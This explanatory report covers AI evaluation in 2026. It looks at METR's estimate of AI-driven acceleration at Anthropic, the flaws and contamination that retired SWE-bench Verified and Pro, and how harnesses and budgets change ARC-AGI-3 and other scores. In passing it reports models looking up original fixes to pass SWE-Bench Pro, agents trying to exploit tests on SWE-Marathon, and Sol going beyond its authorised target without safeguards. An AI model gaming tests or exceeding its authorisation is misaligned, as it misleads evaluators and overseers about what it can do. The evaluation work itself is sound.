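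Research also requires computing power for experiments. Kwa borrows a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of research = (researcher output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Growth in computing power does not count towards an AI-attributable doubling, so this calculation holds it fixed. The pace is then 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8, times what it was. To double the pace, each researcher would have to produce about 3.5 times as much as before.

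Small changes in the assumptions alter the result. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers wrote more lines of code when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate is 1.83 times as many, which he calls sketchy, with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code has grown longer by the same factor without doing more, its useful code has risen only 4.4 times. But the gain is larger if AI also makes researchers 1.3 times as productive at everything else. The table applies both formulas to each case.

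| Assumption | Rise in useful code | Rise in output per researcher | Rise in pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the code counts in full | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| AI makes code 1.83 times as long | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| All the code counts, and AI makes other work 1.3 times as productive | 8 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

None of these cases reaches two. In March, staff's median estimate was four times their normal output, which would give 2.1 by the same formula, above the threshold. Yet the next month, in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic described its acceleration as "well short" of a doubling. Anthropic had not published how it reached that judgement, so Kwa could not tell where their estimates differed, but he suspected they were mostly measuring different things.

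Faster coding could also move the bottleneck elsewhere. If engineers write code faster than their colleagues can review it, or if experiments wait for chips, further gains in coding will do little to speed up research overall. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd similarly wrote in spring 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

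### Measuring the pace directly

Anthropic can avoid much of this guesswork by measuring how quickly its models improve. It uses AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a score, fits a trend to the scores over time, and compares the slope before a chosen date with the slope after it:

acceleration = points per year after the date ÷ points per year before it

The result depends heavily on the date chosen for the break in the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two of Anthropic's estimates from the Mythos Preview card. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or about 4.3 times. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the higher figure rests mostly on one jump between two models. A few more releases were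 needed to tell whether Anthropic had made one unusually good model or was now improving its models faster.

Later models made a lasting change look more likely. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.) Anthropic did not judge that the model had crossed the threshold. The estimate in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7 times.

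The slope shows how fast capabilities are improving, but not why. Better research ideas, more staff or more computing power could all make it steeper. To work out how much of the speedup comes from AI, an evaluator needs information from inside the company.

### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic with access to internal data. They saw surveys, counts of code, benchmark scores for unreleased models, spending on AI agents, and figures on training compute and the efficiency of Anthropic's methods. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Their report came out on 5 November.

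METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This was higher than the Haiku 5.5 estimate because METR included newer, unreleased models, two of which had finished training between August and October. Anyone who compared only released models would have missed the most recent part of the acceleration.

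The statistical interval leaves out doubts about whether the index is a good measure. METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening, gives reasons the estimate could be too high or too low. AECI concentrates on tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, making the recent pace look faster by comparison. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently and AECI had sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects grew.

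METR looked for other causes of the acceleration and was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Before seeing the data, METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely because research tends to bring diminishing returns and depends on computing power, so other inputs would have had to grow remarkably fast. Most of the team changed its mind after seeing the data, which makes the finding somewhat more persuasive, although team members still disagreed.

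Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose how much they relied on the removed material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

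METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders depend on that version more than on any other public document for information about the threshold.

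### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 a few days after METR's report. Anthropic's own estimate of the acceleration was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, but it concluded that its use of the model did not double the pace of its AI research. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the system card, objected that Anthropic could not say this with confidence. When Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher.

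The disagreement is partly about whether Anthropic has to show that the pace has doubled before it acts, or has to act unless it can rule out a doubling. An estimate of 1.88 is too low to show a doubling and much too high to rule one out. Anthropic used its old automated tasks to rule the ability out, and OpenAI took the same cautious approach to Astra's hacking ability in August. Under that standard, Mythos 5.2 would have crossed the threshold.

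The strongest argument on Anthropic's side is that AI may have caused only part of the acceleration. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. For AI's part to amount to a doubling, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate. That figure is above both central estimates, but within METR's range and just within Anthropic's interval. The 80% is very uncertain, so this argument makes it less likely that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but it doesn't settle the question.

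The choice of baseline may favour the critics. Version 3.0 of the policy compared the pace with 2018–2024, while METR's baseline starts in March 2024. Epoch, the research group behind the original index, believes progress across the field became faster in early 2024. The current pace would be a larger multiple of the pace in the slower years before that. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside the policy and thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, but did not present this as METR's official position.

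Some of the evidence describes models other than the released Mythos 5.2. METR's estimate included a newer internal model. METR had also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, which was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The early version completed most of a set of unpublished research tasks, each representing about a month of academic work. METR thought it unlikely that this version could fully automate Anthropic's AI research, but was not certain. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the released version to stay under the threshold. The difference between the two versions is consistent with that, but could have many other causes.

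The day after the release, Anthropic updated the filing for its planned stock market listing and stated that it had met the threshold. The policy applies if the company comes to "observe or expect" the specified acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not claim to have observed a doubling from current models. Mowshowitz thinks it should have, but both now agree that the policy's threshold has been met.

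Before then, Anthropic had said it did not expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. It was considering a further change to the RSP to keep people in control of that work. McCandlish had also promised new safety and security measures and a report on where the company stood in relation to its policy.

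## SWE-bench Verified and Pro: how a benchmark is built, saturated and withdrawn

Anthropic's research tasks stopped being useful for its threshold once its models could complete nearly all of them. Two versions of SWE-bench, a public test of whether models can fix real software, also stopped being useful in 2026. OpenAI had recommended both but dropped SWE-bench Verified in February and SWE-Bench Pro in July. The best scores had passed 80% by then, and OpenAI had found that many tasks were faulty and that models had seen some of the answers in training.

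### How a bug report becomes a test

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the project's maintainers can accept or reject. The researchers kept accepted changes that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each change. In 2,294 cases, at least one test went from failing to passing, and these became the benchmark's tasks.

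In each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to edit the code. It doesn't see the tests. The grader runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, along with others (typically about 50) that check whether the edit has broken anything else. The edited code has to pass all of them.

This produces realistic tasks with little extra work, because programmers have already written the problem, a solution and the tests. But they wrote the tests to check one particular fix, often after a long discussion about how that fix should work, so someone who solves the problem differently may fail.

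Claude 2, the best model Jimenez and colleagues tried, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A keyword search picked out files for it to read, and it had to write each fix without running any code.

### Screening by hand

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework but suspected that the benchmark made models look less capable than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a task based on a user's report that a setting called "copy" had no effect. To pass the hidden test, a model had to produce a warning worded exactly as in the original fix. The maintainers had settled on that wording in a discussion the model couldn't see.

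OpenAI asked 93 software developers to check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task separately, and OpenAI discarded the task if any of them found a serious problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% overall. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

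GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Part of the increase could have come from easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which would be expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks. Most of the remaining tasks were small. The developers estimated that an experienced programmer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks and more than an hour for only 45.

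By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%. The rise from 2% overstates how much models had improved, because OpenAI had removed many impossible tasks and later models could run code and explore the project themselves.

### The tasks that models kept failing

The best score had risen only six points in the previous six months, from 74.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examined the 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found.

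They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a pull request that fixed three issues, but the description covered only one of them. The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

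In all, 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty, or 16.4%. If passing them required inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The best models were already within three points of that limit, and a score well above 84% would need an explanation other than programming skill. The limit is approximate, because a model might guess the right function name from the style of the surrounding code, and some of the tasks that o3 solved may also be faulty.

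Faulty tasks also account for more of a model's failures as the model improves. If b is the share of tasks that are impossible and p is the share of sound tasks a model solves, then:

share of failures due to impossible tasks = b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − p))

If 16.4% of the tasks are impossible, they account for 28% of the failures of a model that solves half of the sound tasks, and 80% of the failures of a model that solves 95% of the sound tasks. Faults that mattered fairly little in 2024 could therefore hide most of the difference between the best models of 2026.

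### Signs of contamination

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, taken from the Django project, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, about as much as the best score had gained in six months.

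To look for contamination in its own and other companies' models, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the description and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them while questioning the models, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

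This is good evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had been trained on, because their training data included details that the descriptions left out. On a faulty task, a model that has memorized the original fix can outperform a model that is better at programming but hasn't memorized it.

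OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, which runs 484 of the tasks independently, had estimated that 5–10% of the set was faulty. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a successor, *SWE-Bench Pro*, from the data company Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) collected 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and tried to keep them out of training data. The 731 public tasks came only from projects with copyleft licences, whose conditions might deter companies from training on the code. The team kept 858 similar tasks secret so that they could later check whether models did suspiciously well on the public ones. The other 276 came from private code that Scale had bought from start-ups. The tasks were also bigger, with original fixes that changed an average of 107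 lines in four files, compared with 33 lines in fewer than two files for SWE-bench.

Deng and colleagues knew that tests could be too strict, so they added written requirements to the tasks and, where necessary, the function names that the tests expected. GPT-5 scored 25.9% with these additions and 8.4% without them. They attributed the difference to tests rejecting good solutions, although the additions may also have made the tasks easier.

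According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the two figures come from very different conditions. The 23.3% matches Deng and colleagues' result for GPT-5 at medium effort, with a limit of 50 steps and $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limits and 41.8% in their main results, while Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard lists it at 36.3%. Anthropic reported the 80.3% for its own model, Claude Fable 5, according to Wombatech's guide to the benchmark. Measured from 41.8%, the best score still rose quickly but slightly less than doubled.

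Some models were also looking up the answers. An agent could find the real fix on the web or in the project's full history, which the official test environment included. Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, examined successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of them. When Cursor blocked access to the history and restricted access to the web, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Successes with a retrieved fix had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only about 14. The model could therefore apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix, though it may have remembered some of the fixes.

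Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro over this problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that runs the benchmark itself, kept it but hid the project history and blocked GitHub, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It warned that stronger models might still find a way around these measures.

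### Tests that are too strict and tests that are too lenient

For its July audit, OpenAI used an automated filter to flag 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and five engineers separately reviewed it. The agent review found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

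An honest score can exceed 70%, because some of the broken tasks are too easy. When tests check only part of the requested feature, an incomplete fix can pass, which inflates scores. Overly strict tests and vague or misleading descriptions mostly lower scores. The table separates the two kinds of fault. Where engineers gave a task several labels, it uses the most common one.

| | Review by AI agents | Review by engineers |
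|---|---|---|
| Tests too lenient | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Other faults, which mostly lower scores | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| All broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Highest score if a model fails every task in the second row | 76.7% | 75.3% |

In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an independent tester who had checked the whole set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The upper end of that range is close to the figure in the second row. The tester reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

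Fable 5's 80.3% and the 87.1% that Opus 4.8 scored when it could look up fixes are above both limits in the last row. With the history and web blocked, Opus 4.8 scored just below both limits. This fits the idea that the highest scores depended partly on finding or remembering the original fixes, although models can also pass some badly described tasks by guessing well.

Lenient tests are probably more common than these audits suggest. In February OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 tended to fail, so it was unlikely to find many tasks whose tests were too easy to pass. The July filter also used models' attempts and the tests themselves, but reviewers looked only at the tasks it flagged.

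When a developer uses the score in a safety decision, overly strict tests can hide an ability that should trigger safeguards, while lenient tests and contamination make a model look more capable than it is. An inflated score might result in unnecessary restrictions, or lead a customer to trust the model with work it can't do.

OpenAI was judging tests that its own models take. A developer could be tempted to dismiss a benchmark on which its rivals do better, and the 80.3% that OpenAI quoted in July was a rival's score. However, OpenAI had also published evidence of contamination in its own models, and the independent check found similar faults. A developer can also afford to run a model 64 times on every task and pay several engineers to review each failure, which few outsiders could. The best protection against bias is for the auditor to publish its verdicts on every task so that others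 can check them.

### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't directly observe traits such as intelligence or personality. SWE-bench measures whether a model's code passes certain tests. Anyone who treats the score as a measure of software engineering skill is assuming that the tests accept good work and reject bad work, that the tasks resemble an engineer's job, and that the model hasn't seen the answers.

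*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well academic benchmarks support such claims. A search of 46,114 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024 found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model screened these, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

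Nearly every article had a weakness. About 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from easily available data. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, even though sampling error alone can produce a small lead for one model. About 53% gave evidence that their benchmark was valid.

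These percentages depend on fairly subjective judgements. Two reviewers read 46 of the articles separately, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including many that appear in system cards.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define what they are measuring, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They also recommend preparing for contamination, using statistics to compare models, studying the errors models make and justifying the claim that the benchmark is valid. SWE-bench Verified did badly at keeping other skills out of the score, since models had to guess names, and at preparing for contamination, since the answers were public. OpenAI's audits studied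 models' errors thoroughly, but the first came 18 months after the benchmark's release.

Researchers can also check a benchmark's validity by comparing it with other benchmarks. Tests that measure the same property should rank models similarly, and tests of different properties should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently. Capability benchmarks for different skills, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed with each other as much as benchmarks for the same skill did.

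Developers could easily be misled by a model's accuracy score on BBQ, a set of questions meant to reveal social bias. This score is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Desai and colleagues found that it agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A higher score may therefore reflect better reasoning rather than less bias. They tested only single-turn tasks, so their results don't show whether coding-agent benchmarks have the same problem.

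### Repairing a benchmark

Epoch AI took a different approach with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. In May 2026, its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released a corrected version in June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, leaving 338.

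Epoch also retested some older models, and their scores rose but their ranking stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which cites Epoch's posts. Even a benchmark with many errors can show which model is better if the errors lower every model's score about equally. The same errors would be more serious for a safety threshold that depends on a particular score.

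FrontierMath was easier to repair than SWE-bench. Each FrontierMath problem has a definite answer that a program can check, so the makers can often fix an error by correcting the question or the answer. A coding task may have many good solutions, and its tests have to accept all of them. Most of FrontierMath is also private, while anyone can look up the original fixes for SWE-bench. OpenAI, though, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

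### Keeping the old test or writing a new one

A fixed benchmark lets people compare models released years apart. If the tasks change between models, a higher score could come from a better model or an easier test. But a fixed public benchmark gradually leaks into training data and becomes saturated, leaving little room for scores to rise. A new benchmark restores that room, but its scores can't be compared directly with older models' scores on the old one.

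Jimenez and colleagues had planned for this in 2023. Their method could produce new tasks from issues people reported after a model's training ended, so the model couldn't have seen the fixes. Developers still kept using the same 500 tasks for 18 months. New issues are cheap to collect, but OpenAI's screening had shown that many would need to be thrown out, and it is expensive to pay three programmers to check each one.

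Artificial Analysis now uses one index for current models and another for progress over time. According to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the version of the main index released in October 2026 gives 60% of its weight to tests that are private or have hidden answers. When the company changed versions, the gap between the leading model and the strongest open-weight model (one that anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. IT之家 thinks the old public questions had inflated the open models' scores. That may be right, but the new index also gives more weight to agent tasks, and the strongest open model it counted had not yet been released for download.

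The company's separate Progress Index places models released since November 2022 on a single scale. Linking old and new tests on such a scale requires models that have been run on both, and it works best if the tests measure the same ability. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that many capability benchmarks rank models in a similar order, which supports a general scale but makes it harder to tell how much a model has improved at one skill, such as programming.

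For programming, Artificial Analysis uses Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0. FrontierCode has 132 tasks from real open-source projects. It scores each solution on whether the project's maintainers would accept it, and gives zero to any solution that fails an essential check. This should catch sloppy code that passes the tests, but the scores depend on the maintainers' standards. The best open-weight (downloadable) model scored 28%, leaving plenty of room for improvement.

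Other new benchmarks use longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks, and agents process an average of 27 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. In June, the best agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks, and in 13.8% of attempts an agent tried to exploit the test instead of doing the work. With so few tasks, solving one more would raise a model's score by five points.

Not all developers have followed OpenAI's advice. In August, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) still reported a SWE-Bench Pro score for a scientific model. The model's developers had changed the test environment so that agents couldn't find the answers in the project's history.

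Some companies now build private benchmarks from their own work. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, from the data company Snowflake, describes 65 tasks taken from pull requests by the company's engineers. The engineers wanted to know which agent would work best on their code, which is mostly in Java and C++ and far larger than the Python projects in SWE-bench. They checked each task for faults but still grade it with the tests from the original change. The best agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three attempts, so by that measure the benchmark was nearly saturated when Snowflake published it.

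## ARC-AGI-3: how the test set-up changes the score

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, a non-profit that builds AI benchmarks, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The two harnesses differ mainly in how much a model can remember from one move to the next. ARC Prize gives models no web search, which some agents had used to find answers and raise their scores on another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

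### How the games work

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. According to the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help little. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine the rules a player has learned so far.

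ARC Prize has made 25 of the games public. It keeps another 55 for testing commercial models (the semi-private set) and 55 more for a competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two of them finished it on their first try. ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two testers finished each one, not that a typical person could. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

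A model earns points for finishing levels in few moves:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here a is the number of moves the model makes, and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level. Thinking doesn't count as a move. A model that takes twice as many moves as people gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model when it reaches five times h, where completing the level would earn at most 4%.

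Later levels count for more of the score. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 and the last 5/15, so a model that matches people on the first four and fails the last gets 67%. A model that finishes every level but uses 26% more moves than people gets 63%. Astra's 62.7% therefore doesn't mean it solved 62.7% of the games.

### Why memory matters so much

With the Standard harness, a model can leave notes for itself in its replies, but the harness discards the private reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning. It also uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary when the record of the game gets too long.

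In July, OpenAI looked into the effect of lost memory after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in ARC Prize's official test. Sol could see its past moves and short notes but had to work out the game again before every move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 grids. Games can last much longer than that; ARC Prize quotes a note that Astra wrote at frame 708 of one game.

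A model that forgets a rule must use extra moves to rediscover it, and its score falls with the square of those extra moves. Forgetting is likely to lower the score most on the later levels, which depend on earlier discoveries and carry the most weight.

In OpenAI's own test, keeping Sol's reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. ARC Prize then found an even larger effect with Astra on the semi-private games. The table gives ARC Prize's results by reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it replies, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

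| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

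Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. Unexpectedly, Astra also scored higher on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. Chance may explain part of that result, because ARC Prize runs each setting only once.

### Two views of a fair test

ARC Prize wants a common harness, the software around a model, so that people can compare models from different companies. It also wants to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who wrote the harness. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for ARC-AGI-3 after studying a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness apparently contained strategies that worked only in some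 games.

That objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, because retained reasoning and summaries are useful in almost any long task. ARC Prize had predicted that the most general ideas from harness research would end up in developers' products.

OpenAI argues that evaluators should test a model the way people use it. It trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, as they do in ChatGPT and Codex. The comparison with people also supports this view, because ARC Prize's testing policy aims to give people and models the same procedure, and the human testers could remember what they were thinking on the previous move.

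A shared harness can also favour some models. A model trained to rely on retained reasoning will probably lose more performance without it than one that usually writes notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface, without features that Claude's interface already had. ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

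But if each developer chooses its own settings, outsiders can't tell how much of a lead comes from the model. A developer could also try many settings and publish the best result. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call this "benchmaxxing", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The Standard score is better for comparing how well models perform, including how well they take notes, when they all get the same minimal help. The Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what customers can do with Astra, since any developer who pays for OpenAI's service can turn on the same features. For a safety threshold, the higher score matters more, because people who might misuse the model can turn on those features too.

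Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web, which had made this mistake itself, gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison. ARC Prize promised to label both kinds of result, but in late November its *Results* page still listed one figure per model without naming the harness. It gave 30.16% for Claude Opus 5, from July, and 99.95% for GPT-6. The first probably came from the Standard harness and the second from the Provider Adapter, so comparing them would exaggerate the progress. By then, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all passed 97% on that list, so the benchmark was close to saturated.

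### Tools, safeguards and budgets

Tools can matter as much as memory in elicitation. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no such help.

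Evaluators also choose whether to leave a model's safeguards on. Removing them, as SecureBio did when it tested the "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol, helps measure what the model knows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a different kind of test, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards that customers' versions have. That figure reflects the model's own tendencies, and the rate for customers could be lower.

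Budgets are harder to choose well, because more money or time can turn a failure into a success. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed and nobody had solved by August. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Models get one attempt at each problem and up to 72 hours of working time. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five models with a budget of $300 per problem, and Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%.

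Epoch lists solutions from its other attempts separately. Astra has reportedly solved five of the problems across all attempts. That total better indicates what the model can do with enough tries, but it is a poor guide to how often Astra succeeds unless Epoch also gives the number of attempts and their cost. The official score of two out of 68 is more useful for comparing models because each gets the same budget.

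Even a fixed budget can favour one model. Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as Sol, so $300 buys two and a half times as much text from Sol. If OpenAI cut Astra's price, Astra could work for longer and might score higher without having improved. For a separate set of open problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) instead gives each model four attempts of up to a million output tokens each. A price cut would make no difference there, but a model that costs far more to run would get the same allowance as a cheap one.

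### How little ten runs can settle

UK AISI has a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs, and a later checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. The success rate appears to have doubled, but both results are very uncertain.

The usual formula for the standard error is unreliable with so few runs. The Clopper–Pearson method is an exact alternative that gives the range of true success rates that could plausibly have produced each result. For 3 successes in 10, the lower limit is the success rate at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times. The upper limit is the rate at which it would have the same chance of succeeding three times or fewer. This gives a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

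The intervals overlap a great deal, but that alone doesn't rule out a real difference, and comparing the two checkpoints directly is more informative. If they were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, UK AISI would need roughly 40 runs of each checkpoint.

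One success in ten runs is still enough to show that a model can complete the attack. An attacker may also be able to try repeatedly. Even if the true success rate were 7%, ten independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success.

### What a report must state

Another tester who wants to repeat a score needs to know:

- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on;
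- the harness code, including the instructions, the tools and what happens when the record gets too long;
- the reasoning effort and the limits on tokens, time and money, with prices if the limit is in money;
- the number of attempts, how the tester combined them and how unfinished runs counted;
- the version of the task set and the exact scoring rule.

ARC Prize publishes much of this, including its code, model settings and game replays, but there are inconsistencies. Its policy limits each run to $10,000, but every Astra run in the table cost more. Its paper gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, but the formula squares 1.15, which allows 132%. The paper also describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, while the testing policy describes them as harder. Sol's official scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones fit the paper's description.

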